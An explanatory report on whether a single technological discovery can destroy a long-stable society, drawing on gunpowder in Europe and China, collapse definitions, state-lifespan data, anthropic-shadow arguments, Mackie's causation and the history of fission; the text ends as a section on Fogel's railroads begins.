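# Whether one technological discovery can destroy a long-stable society

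## The claim and its five premises

The claim is that a single technological discovery can destroy a society that has kept the same basic order for centuries. Historians of technology make versions of this claim about weapons and machines. Archaeologists encounter it when they study why states and settlements failed, and writers on catastrophic risk apply it to modern civilisation as a whole.

Gunpowder is the usual example. In 1449 the French king's artillery battered down the castles that the English still held in Normandy at a rate of five a month. Joseph Needham, the best-known Western historian of Chinese science, cites this campaign in his lecture *The guns of Kaifêng-Fu* (1979). He uses it to support an old view among European historians that the first cannon of the fourteenth century doomed the castle, and with it the military aristocracy whose power rested on castles and armoured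 cavalry. On this view, gunpowder ended a social order that had lasted most of a thousand years.

Stories of this kind are old. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that printing, gunpowder and the magnet had "changed the whole face and state of things throughout the world" (quoted on the quotation site WIST). Karl Marx tied feudal society to the hand-mill and industrial capitalism to the steam-mill. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits that remark with launching the modern debate over whether technology determines the shape of a society. The historian Leo Marx, in *Technology*, recalls American schools teaching children about James Watt and the steam engine and Eli Whitney and the cotton gin long before universities took the subject seriously. A single invention with a date is easy to present as a cause, and most people have learned a few such stories by the time they leave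 school.

Needham's lecture also gives a reason for caution. China had gunpowder first and fought with it for about five centuries, yet its bureaucratic state looked much the same at the end as at the start.

### What the words mean

A society is a population with shared institutions that outlast any one of its members. The word can refer to a people, a state or global civilisation, and the claim depends heavily on which is meant. Cumming and Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, point out that arguments about the collapse of the Roman empire tacitly concern only its western half.

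Long stability means keeping the same basic political and economic order for several generations, through the usual bad harvests, wars and disputed successions. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter requires a shorter period in a passage from his 1988 book on collapse, reproduced in Synthetic Zero's *Joseph Tainter on ‘Collapse’* (2021). He counts the loss of a level of complexity as a collapse only if the society had been at that level, or developing toward it, for more than one or two generations. The longer period applies here because the claim concerns orders that have lasted for centuries.

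A discovery is new knowledge of how to do something, as distinct from the device people build with that knowledge and the wide use of the device. Chinese alchemists had recorded an early form of gunpowder by the ninth century. Soldiers were using it as a slow match in a flame-thrower by 919, a military encyclopaedia gave regular formulae in 1044, and true cannon appeared only in the later thirteenth century. Roughly six hundred years therefore passed between the discovery and the French king's tour of Normandy. Nothing guaranteed the later steps, because generations can pass without anyone turning knowledge into a working technique, and people may not adopt a technique even when it works.

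In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper on technologies that could wreck civilisation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "technology" much more broadly, to include scientific ideas, organisational methods, institutional designs and ideologies. That suits his purpose of surveying every danger that invention might bring. But it would make the present claim too easy to satisfy, because a monarchy that fell to a new political doctrine would count as a society destroyed by technology.

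A society is destroyed when its order and the institutions that sustained it disappear within about a generation and nobody restores that order. It is transformed when its institutions change deeply but the population and much of its culture carry on. This sense of "destroyed" is close to Tainter's definition of collapse as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Roman (2023) explains in *Theories and Models* that complexity here includes social ranks, specialised occupations, an elite that regulates political and economic life, and the rule of law.

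Cumming and Peterson leave out complexity because they think it is too hard to measure. They set four conditions for collapse. The system must lose its identity, meaning the key actors, components and relationships that make it the same system from one decade to the next. The loss must be fast, which for human societies typically means under 25 years. It must also be substantial, and its consequences must last longer than a generation. The first condition is the useful one here, because it requires anyone making the claim to specify in advance what would have to disappear.

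Defining collapse as the fall of a political order faces a serious objection. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, observe that the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century would then count as collapse, though most people welcomed it. They would reserve the word for a society that can no longer provide most of its members with basic needs such as water, food and security. Tainter's view is closer to this than his best-known sentence suggests. In a second quotation in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*, he describes the failure or disappearance of a structure "that provides services to the population".

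Whether the Maya collapsed depends partly on how collapse is defined. Researchers agree that the class of divine kings had largely disappeared by the end of the classic period, around 900 to 1000 CE. Some call this a collapse and cite the loss of population, while others see only the end of a warring elite and consider the later Maya resilient. For Steel and colleagues, the answer depends on whether people died of starvation, disease and war or mostly moved away in search of something better.

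This report defines a society's destruction as the end of its institutions, so a society can be destroyed even if nearly everyone in it is relieved. For example, a colonial empire can end as a political order while the peoples it ruled survive. How much people suffered is important, but it does not determine whether the order ended.

### Four outcomes of a discovery

A society may absorb a powerful discovery, as Needham says China did with gunpowder. In his account, China had no armoured knights or feudal castles, so gunpowder "simply supplemented" existing weapons and left the civil and military bureaucracy unchanged.

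The discovery may instead transform the society. Needham says that gunpowder helped to shatter European feudalism, but his own dates fit transformation better than destruction. Europeans were firing cannon by 1327, and the Normandy campaign came 122 years later. The population, the Church and the monarchies all carried on through those roughly five generations. Even the claim that gunpowder transformed European society is Needham's thesis and not settled history.

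Sometimes only the rulers change. The Mongols valued gunpowder in the fighting that put Khubilai Khan on the Chinese throne, but Needham writes that each new foreign conqueror had to govern through the existing bureaucracy. A court chronicler might well have recorded the conquest as the end of the world, but a farmer who paid taxes to that bureaucracy would have had less reason to see it that way.

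Another premise is that the society may be destroyed. Bostrom's examples are the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. He thinks the European inventions that enabled ocean travel and the projection of force overseas could count as a fatal event for them. He is surely right about the scale of the loss, but these were several inventions used by people who came to conquer and settle, which is quite different from a single discovery.

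Much of the claim's apparent support comes from confusing these outcomes, such as by describing a change of dynasty, or a slow change in who holds land and fights wars, as the death of a civilisation. Any test of the claim therefore has to start by identifying exactly what ended.

### How large a loss counts

Bostrom sets a threshold for the devastation of global civilisation that people could in principle measure. The event must be at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Both figures are well outside modern experience. According to Bostrom, 15 per cent is more than double the combined share of the world's population that died in the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered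 within a few years.

He describes a version of his hypothesis that sets the bar at human extinction, but he chose a lower bar because he wants to know how bad things would have to be before people who distrust surveillance, or who value national sovereignty, would accept much more policing or a world government. The threshold therefore measures harm and does not directly measure the loss of an order. A world that lost a sixth of its people and rebuilt the same states and markets within twenty years would have suffered devastation without being destroyed in the sense defined above. An order could also be destroyed with few deaths and no slump, if the system of states gave way to something else.

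A small society needs another standard, because it could disappear completely without meeting this one. Fifteen per cent of the present world population is over a billion people, while Tuvalu, the Pacific island state, has about ten thousand. Applying the same percentages locally does not help much, since most past societies left no figures for GDP, and population loss is a poor guide to whether a society survives. A small people could lose a sixth of its members to an epidemic and keep every institution it had. It could also lose its institutions with hardly a death, if everyone emigrated and the state dissolved. Tuvalu amended its constitution in 2023 to declare that it would continue to exist even without its territory, and Steel and colleagues take that possibility seriously, provided that other states recognise it and admit its people.

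Cumming and Peterson therefore let the threshold vary with the society and with what defines it. The cases they list have all been called collapses, but they vary widely. The Lowland Maya population of Guatemala fell by over 90 per cent between about 790 and 890. In the Akkadian collapse, the number of settlements dropped by 40 per cent and the settled area by 70 per cent. Detroit lost about 60 per cent of its people in some 60 years. On these figures alone, neither the Maya nor the Detroit decline meets Cumming and Peterson's condition of speed, because both lasted much longer than 25 years. A case for collapse needs a date by which the loss was complete, as well as a large loss. For a small society, the workable standard is to name the institutions that defined it, then check whether they disappeared within a generation and whether anyone restored them.

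### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that one discovery can destroy a stable society can mean three things, and each requires quite different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is only that a single technological discovery could destroy a long-stable society. One coherent scenario is enough to establish this, and Bostrom imagines one in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

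A stronger version of the claim holds that one technological discovery has already destroyed a long-stable society. This version needs an actual example. Bostrom, who takes the danger seriously, thinks that no civilisation has been "destroyed – as opposed to transformed" by its own inventions, though he allows that inventions made elsewhere have destroyed some. In a note he also mentions local populations, such as the people of Easter Island, who on Jared Diamond's account cut down their own forests and suffered for it. That is a weak example for this claim, because felling trees was a practice and hardly a discovery.

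The strongest version of the claim predicts that a technological discovery is likely to destroy our own society. Bostrom claims less. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a "black ball" is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He calls it an open question whether the urn holds a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it does not. Even if it does, he argues that devastation follows only if technological development continues and the world remains about as loosely policed and governed as it is now.

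The versions of the claim are easy to confuse. An imagined weapon is not evidence about the past, and the conquest of a people on another continent is only weak evidence about the odds for a civilisation that now spans the planet. A false prediction would not show that such destruction is impossible.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in full, the argument for the prediction runs as follows.

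1. A stable record does not show that a society would survive a discovery unlike any it has met.
2. Some possible discovery would make the society's order unworkable.
3. The society will meet such a discovery, through its own search or through outsiders.
4. The effects will come faster than the society can adapt.
5. That discovery, and not a bundle of causes, will explain the ending.

The first premise is meant to counter the argument that a society which has survived everything for centuries will survive a new discovery too. China's survival of gunpowder is good evidence only about China and gunpowder. The premise removes a reason for confidence, but it isn't a reason to expect trouble.

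In the second premise, a discovery makes an order "unworkable" only if it takes away something the order depends on. Making the order costly or unpleasant is not enough. Knightly rule in Europe, as Needham describes it, depended on walls and armour, while the Chinese bureaucracy depended on neither. The danger therefore depends on both the discovery and the order it affects.

The third premise allows a society either to make the discovery itself or to get it from outsiders. Chinese alchemists stumbled on an explosive while looking for elixirs of long life. Europe received the knowledge from the east in the second half of the thirteenth century, perhaps through friars or merchants, though Needham admits that he can only guess who carried it. The difference matters for defence because a state may restrain its own researchers but has little control over foreign ones. Global civilisation has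 no outsiders on Earth, so it can only make the discovery itself.

In the fourth premise, speed is relative to the society. An effect that takes a century may still be too fast for some institutions, but by the definition above it can destroy a society only if the loss itself happens within about a generation.

Popular histories skip the fifth premise more often than the others. As Needham himself says, an improved trebuchet, a siege engine that used a counterweight to hurl stones, already threatened the strongest castle walls in the century before gunpowder reached Europe. The cannon therefore loses some of the credit. Cumming and Peterson found 14 different mechanisms of collapse in the 17 cases they reviewed, which is a good reason to be wary of explanations that rely on a single cause.

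The three versions of the claim draw on these premises differently:

| Premise | It is possible | It has happened | It is likely to happen to us |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The record is no guarantee | Yes | No: a real case would prove it | Yes |
| 2. Some discovery makes the order unworkable | Yes | Yes, for an actual discovery | Yes |
| 3. The society will meet it | No | No: the meeting is already a fact | Yes |
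| 4. The effects outrun adaptation | Yes, in the imagined case | Yes, on the dates | Yes |
| 5. The discovery explains the ending | Yes, in the imagined case | Yes, on the evidence | Yes |

Only the prediction depends on the third premise. It also requires the other four to be true of the same discovery, which makes it far more demanding than it sounds. Suppose someone grants the first premise outright and gives each of the rest a probability of 70 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true. The product is about 24 per cent. To reach even odds, each of the four would need a probability of about 84 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration. The probabilities must also cover every discovery that might qualify, because multiplying them for only one candidate understates the danger.

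## What a long stable record does and does not prove

The first premise is that a long stable record does not guarantee survival. The record is still some evidence of resilience, since a society that has lasted 250 years has presumably come through famines, bad kings and lost wars. How strong that evidence is depends on what the society actually went through in those years.

### Counting the years

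A society's hazard rate is the chance that it ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. If the rate is constant, the society's age doesn't affect its chance of surviving. With a hazard rate of 0.4 per cent a year, a society has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting another 250 years, whether it is new or a thousand years old.

Nobody knows the hazard rate of a real society in advance. A long record helps here, because a society with a high rate would probably have ended already. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula for this kind of inference in the eighteenth century, while working on the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. He began by treating every possible chance of success, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Applied to a society that has survived for n years, his rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it survives the next one. The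 chance of lasting m more years is the product of the yearly chances:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. With n and m both at 250, a society that has been stable for 250 years has a 251/501, or about 50 per cent, chance of lasting another 250, even though the rule counts every year survived in its favour. Under this rule, the same society has a 99.6 per cent chance of surviving the next year and a 91 per cent chance of surviving the next 25.

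The rule also gives generous odds of survival into the very distant future. It gives the same society a 5 per cent chance of lasting another 4,750 years, based only on the society's age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises a closely related rule, proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, for the same reason. Applied in 1993 to the journal *Nature*, Gott's rule gives even odds of more than 123 further years of publication, and one chance in twenty of more than 2,337. These figures leave out everything known about publishing, which a forecaster with that knowledge would want to use.

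Laplace's rule assumes that every year is a fresh trial with the same unknown chance of survival, which means the future must resemble the past in whatever matters for survival. The rule provides no way to test this assumption, and a new discovery could make it false.

### Russell's chicken

The best-known illustration of how the assumption fails comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, and the chicken comes to expect food when it sees him. One day he wrings its neck. Russell remarks that the chicken would have benefited from "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature".

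Suppose the chicken knew Laplace's rule. After 100 days of meals, it would put the chance of being fed tomorrow at 101/102, or about 99 per cent. Each further day of meals raises this estimate and also brings the chicken closer to the weight at which the farmer will kill it. To foresee the killing, the chicken needs to know why the farmer is feeding it, not more days of data, because the same motive explains both the meals and the killing.

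A society can be wrong to expect its past success to continue if that success depended on a condition that a discovery removes. A lord whose family had held a castle for three centuries could reasonably expect his grandson to hold it too, as long as nobody could knock down the walls.

Russell's story of the chicken that is fed every day until the farmer kills it doesn't show that a long record is worthless or that disaster is due. The chicken was right on every day but one. The ending feels inevitable because readers know about the farmer, but nobody has shown that societies face a similar threat.

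### How long states have lasted

Historians have enough dates to test whether a state's risk of collapse changes with age. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifetimes averaged about 220 years and roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would under a constant hazard. An empire that reached its two-hundredth year was about as likely to fall that year as one in its twentieth. With a constant hazard and a 220-year average, an empire of any age has about a 32 per cent chance of lasting another 250 years. This is well below Laplace's 50 per cent, because past survival does not raise the estimate when the hazard is constant.

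A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023), found instead that the risk of a state ending rises over its first two centuries and then levels off. Its main dataset covered 324 premodern states between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE. The pattern was similar in 291 political units from Seshat, a databank that historians and archaeologists maintain. The study left out more recent states, partly because many still exist and partly because modern states behave differently.

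Scheffer and colleagues applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to work out how the risk of death changes with age. They found too few early endings for the risk to be constant, since more states would then end in their early years than in any later period of the same length. Endings peaked at around 200 years. Of the several mathematical models they compared, the best fit was one in which the risk starts low, climbs and reaches a plateau, which explains how a few states could last for millennia. In humans, by contrast, the risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

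The two studies disagree about young states much more than about old ones. After the first two centuries, both describe a roughly constant risk, so neither supports the idea that a state of 400 years is safer than one of 250. (Some caution is needed even here. If the frailest states end first, the survivors are a tougher group, and a flat average could hide a risk that is still rising in each of them.)

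Missing records may account for the early part of the curve. A state that lasted only a few years leaves little for archaeologists to find, and historians may classify it as a revolt or an interregnum, as they might the eleven-year English Commonwealth. Seshat mostly samples at intervals of 100 years, so a short-lived state can fall between two samples. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand, 2024) tested this explanation with a model in which the hazard never changes, but the chance that a state enters the data grows with its lifespan. Together, these assumptions produce a curve that rises and then falls, much like the real one. The model's fit to the main dataset was only negligibly worse than that of the rising-risk model. It did slightly worse on the Seshat data. Wand does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, but his result makes it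 unsafe to treat the lower risk for young states as established.

A more basic problem with using any of these figures here is that a state can end without its society being destroyed. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which describes the larger collection from which the 324 states come, defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources from a population in a given territory and impose rules on it. An "end" in the dataset can mean a full collapse of political, economic and social institutions, but it can also mean that Rome changed from a republic to an empire, or that a Chinese warlord founded a new dynasty. Khubilai Khan's conquest ended a state in this sense, even though the bureaucracy that Needham describes carried on.

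CSER, the Cambridge research centre that publishes a guide to the dataset, warns users not to confuse the states in it with societies or civilisations. A stricter version counts a state as ended only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. But this version still measures sovereignty, and a conquered people can keep its courts, churches and landowners for much longer than 25 years.

Kemp also left out 30 political units because he could not date them securely or was unsure whether they were states. They include the Maya, Minoan Crete, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), which are among the most famous cases in the literature on collapse. The dataset omits these cases and counts changes of dynasty as endings, so it cannot give the rate at which societies are destroyed. That rate is probably lower than the rate at which states end, since many of the endings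 in the data were only changes of ruler or regime.

The dates also don't show what ended each state, though Kemp hopes to add causes later. For now, the hazard rates combine conquests, coups, droughts and everything else, so they cannot measure the risk from a new technology separately.

### Years survived and dangers survived

For the first premise, what matters is how many comparable discoveries a society has faced, and the number of years it has been stable is only a rough guide to that. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why.

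Suppose that a society is either fragile or robust, and that the two are equally likely at the start. Each time a fragile society meets a dangerous discovery, it has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed. A robust society always survives. A fragile society therefore has a 0.9^k chance of surviving k such discoveries, and the chance that a survivor is fragile is:

(0.5 × 0.9^k) / (0.5 × 0.9^k + 0.5)

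If the society has met no such discovery, k is zero and 0.9^k equals 1. A fragile society was then as likely to survive as a robust one, so the chance of fragility stays at 50 per cent, however many centuries have passed. If it has survived ten such discoveries, 0.9^k is about 0.35 and the chance of fragility falls to about 26 per cent.

| Dangerous discoveries survived | Chance that the society is fragile | Chance that the next one destroys it |
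|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 47% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |

These inputs are only illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. Surviving one danger barely changes the estimate, and a society must survive 28 to bring the chance of fragility below 5 per cent. The evidence is weaker still if the chance of destruction per discovery is 1 per cent instead of 10. Surviving ten discoveries then reduces the chance of fragility only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

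The hard part in practice is deciding which discoveries are comparable. A discovery tests a society's stability only if it threatens something the society depends on, so imperial China's centuries with gunpowder may not have been a test at all. Similarly, a long list of inventions that humanity has survived is weak evidence if most of them, like the zip fastener, posed no such threat.

A discovery may also be too crude at first to test a society's stability. The gunpowder in a tenth-century flame-thrower could not break a stone wall. A society that has lived comfortably with an early version of a technology may still be harmed by a more powerful one.

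A long stable record can reflect either resilience or a lack of testing. Resilience is the size of shock that a society can take and still return to its former order, so evidence for it has to come from shocks and recoveries. A society with a quiet history may have been strong or may simply have been left alone, as Tokugawa Japan largely was for two centuries. A record of invasions, plagues and restorations is better evidence of strength.

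Full granaries, trusted courts and a competent civil service help in almost any emergency, so a society that has handled droughts and invasions has shown something about how it would handle a new machine. This is the best reason to give the record some weight even without a close precedent. How much weight depends on the discovery. A civil service that can organise famine relief could probably also retrain displaced weavers, but that skill would not help much against a weapon that destroyed the capital in an afternoon.

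Repeated shocks can also wear a society down. The calculation above ignores this by giving a fragile society the same 10 per cent risk each time. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), a summary of work by Kemp and his co-authors, reports that each recovery was slower than the one before. Counting only the survivals would have made these societies look safer after each crisis, even though their slowing recoveries suggested they were becoming more fragile. A good record therefore needs to include how quickly and fully the society recovered.

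### The record that survivors see

Another objection to relying on past survival concerns catastrophes that leave nobody to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of such events, because people can only look back on a past in which their ancestors survived. If an event would certainly wipe out humanity, the past will contain no examples of it, however common the event is. The paper concludes that in this extreme case people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates."

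In an invented example, each of 1,000 planets has a 50 per cent chance of suffering a catastrophe during some long period, and each catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone on the planet. Catastrophes strike 500 planets, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their historical record. Historians who took that 9 per cent as the chance of a catastrophe would greatly underestimate the true chance of 50 per cent.

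Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. He agrees with Ćirković and colleagues that, given that life has survived, the true rate of such catastrophes is probably higher than the recorded rate. But he argues that life's long survival is also evidence that they are rare, and that the two effects cancel out, so the historical record is a fair guide to the true rate.

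The cancellation is easier to see with a second group of planets. Take 1,000 safer ones, on which the same catastrophe has only a 10 per cent chance of striking. It misses 900 and hits 100, and people survive on ten of those. Now consider a historian who finds no catastrophe in the record and wants to know which kind of planet she lives on:

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
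| Still inhabited | 550 | 910 |
| Inhabited, with no catastrophe in the record | 500 | 900 |

Among inhabited planets, 91 per cent of the dangerous ones and 99 per cent of the safer ones have a clean record, so the record alone is only weak evidence of which kind she lives on. But the safer group also has more inhabited planets, 910 to 550. When she combines the two facts, the odds are 900 to 500 that her planet is one of the safer ones. She would have got the same odds by ignoring survival and comparing a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe with a 50 per cent chance.

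The disagreement is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Thomas thinks they must, because what someone should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could hardly have had different evidence. This seems right. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect the soldiers meant to miss.

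The dispute matters only for events that would leave no observers. Most destroyed societies leave neighbours, descendants or ruins, so historians can count them, and the main bias in that record is the ordinary loss of evidence that Wand describes. The survivor problem is serious only for the claim about global civilisation, and only if the discovery could kill everyone.

Even there, Thomas's reply restores only some confidence. It works for hazards such as asteroid impacts, which have happened throughout the period of survival and left craters that geologists can date. He accepts that there is little evidence to go on for a new kind of catastrophe caused by a hypothetical technology. Four billion years of life on Earth are good evidence about asteroids, but much weaker evidence about inventions, because nobody was inventing anything for nearly all of that time.

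## When a change can be credited to one discovery

The fifth premise is that a single discovery, rather than a combination of causes, explains why a society ended. A society already has debts, rivals and quarrels when a discovery reaches it, and any of these may have done more damage than the discovery.

### Causes and triggers

A discovery is a sufficient cause of a society's end if it would have ended that society regardless of other conditions, and a necessary cause if the society would have survived without the discovery. Gunpowder was not a sufficient cause, since China's bureaucracy survived it.

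A trigger sets off the failure of a society that was already close to failing. Suppose a state has an empty treasury and an unpaid army, and rebels with a new kind of musket overthrow it. The state would not have fallen that day without the musket, but a bad harvest might have brought it down the following year.

The hazard rate, here the state's chance of ending in a given year, gives a way to measure the difference. If ordinary troubles gave the state a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, then without the musket it had an 11 per cent chance of lasting another ten years and could expect to last about five. If the yearly chance was 0.4 per cent, it had a 96 per cent chance of lasting the ten years and could expect to last about 250. The musket shortened the state's expected life by a few years in the first case and a few centuries in the second. Only the second case would be a good example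 of a discovery destroying a stable society.

Because historians cannot observe how likely a single state was to collapse at a given time, they can instead check whether the state was already losing revenue or territory before the discovery arrived, and how its healthier neighbours coped with the same discovery.

### Mackie's house fire

Most real causes are neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie uses the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit to explain what people mean by "cause" in such cases. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since someone could have knocked over a lighted oil stove. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been a good sprinkler in the right place.

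According to Mackie, the experts mean that the short-circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough to start the fire, and that the other two would not have been enough without the short-circuit. He calls this kind of cause an INUS condition: an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a condition that is itself **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient. The full set of ways for the house to catch fire looks like this:

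(A and B and not C) or (D and E and F) or …

Here A is the short-circuit, B is the flammable material and C is the sprinkler. The second bracket is another complete set of conditions for a fire, such as one involving the oil stove. Saying that A caused this fire implies that A happened, that B was present and C absent, and that no other complete set was present at the time.

Claims that one discovery caused a change are often weakest in ruling out other sufficient causes. The cannon's effect depended on other conditions, including a ruling class that relied on castle walls and a king who could afford a siege train. But the improved trebuchet already threatened the strongest walls, so it may also have been enough, combined with other conditions, to cause the same change. Anyone who credits the cannon has to show that the trebuchet would not have caused that change without it.

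The answer also depends on which group is being compared. Mackie points out that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question. The virus explains why some people in the general population fall ill and others don't, but something else must explain the difference among people who have all been exposed to it. He calls the group being compared the causal field.

Gunpowder is another example. A historian who compares Europe before and after the cannon can credit the change to gunpowder. If she compares Europe with China, which also had gunpowder, she will credit it to European lords' reliance on castles. Both explanations are correct, but a book that gives only the first makes the discovery look more powerful than it was.

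### Inventors have rivals

A single discovery can have several discoverers, though people often imagine only one. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their entry on the steamboat, which names five men with claims to be its sole discoverer.

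The sociologist Robert Merton went further. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem.

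In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the legal scholar Mark Lemley finds the same pattern in the most famous American inventions. Alexander Graham Bell filed for his telephone patent on the same day as Elisha Gray, who had developed a telephone independently. William Sawyer and Albon Man had already patented a light bulb when Thomas Edison found a better filament for it. Lemley's explanation is partly economic. If batteries suddenly become cheaper and last longer, for example, many inventors will see at once that they can make portable versions of existing devices.

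These cases show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews studies that tried to count all the ideas in a field and found much lower rates. In structural biology, more than one team independently worked out the structure of 2.9 per cent of proteins. For American patents, the figure is about 0.02 per cent.

Clancy then estimates how likely an idea is to remain unpublished if a researcher drops it. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). Important ideas attract more people, however. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, which Clancy assumes rather than measures, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12 per cent.

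*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) offers some support for this difference between ideas. Li, Lin and Wu took 12,564 influential papers that had each displaced an older paper in later citations, and grouped them by the paper they displaced. A few groups were very large and most were small, which suggests that some problems attract far more discoverers than others. They take this as support for Merton's main claim, but their measure is loose, since two papers can displace the same predecessor without reporting the same discovery.

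Inventors may also have had more rivals in Bell's time than they do now. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied over 11 million American patents from 1836 to 2023 and found that inventions had become steadily less alike. It also reports a 98 per cent decline in the rate of patent interferences, the proceedings that decide which rival applicant invented something first.

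A common objection to the idea that discoveries are inevitable is that some took every expert by surprise. Lemley accepts that some inventions are true one-offs and says they often come from accidents or failed experiments. Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Gunpowder, which was found by accident, may be an example. An invention can also take a long time to appear even when everything it requires is available. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, notes that the technology and science behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before Charles Townes combined them.

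This evidence makes the inventor less important without making the discovery's effect any smaller. If Bell had died as a child, Gray's telephone would have connected the same cities. When rival inventors are pursuing a discovery that threatens a society, stopping one of them does very little to protect it.

### From the neutron to the bomb

The atomic bomb took at least five steps, although it is often described as the product of one discovery. In 1932 the British physicist James Chadwick identified the neutron, a particle with no electric charge. An atomic nucleus repels the positively charged particles that physicists had been firing at it, but a neutron can pass straight in.

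In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". According to Bostrom, the physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech on the morning of 12 September, went for a walk because it annoyed him, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a nucleus that absorbs one neutron releases two, those two can split two more nuclei, which release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings the number of neutrons passes 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

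Szilard had the principle but knew of no element that would behave this way. The discovery that led to one came in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split, a process Frisch named fission. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had shown that fission releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction requires.

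Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions, but the Paris team published anyway. He also persuaded Albert Einstein to help him warn President Franklin Roosevelt. After further prompting from Britain, the American government set up the Manhattan Project to build a bomb. The hardest part was producing the several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that each weapon needed. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

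Fission is the strongest candidate for "the discovery". Before December 1938 no government could have built a bomb, however much it spent, because nobody knew of a material that would sustain the reaction. Within months of the discovery, physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. But a weapon also required the extra neutrons that keep the reaction going, and an industrial state willing to spend heavily on an uncertain project, which the war gave governments a reason to do. In Mackie's terms, fission was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together produced the bomb.

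The development of nuclear weapons depended more on the physics than on the particular people involved. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but misread the result as evidence of new, heavier elements. Other laboratories were doing similar experiments by 1938, so someone else would probably have found fission soon if Hahn and Strassmann had not. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 with the help of spies, and Bostrom says it would have needed only another year or two without them.

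Fission also shows that a discovery can surprise experts even when several people are likely to make it. Rutherford's confidence that atomic power was impractical proved mistaken, and Szilard's attempt at secrecy failed. A government that wanted to prevent the bomb would have done better to control the uranium and the factories, which were much scarcer than physicists.

### Fogel's railroads

One way to judge how much a discovery contributed to a change is to imagine removing it. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* explains that Mackie, in his later work, calls a cause "necessary in the circumstances" if the effect would not have happened without it. In the removal test, we apply this idea to history by imagining that people lacked the discovery and used the next best thing, with everything else unchanged.

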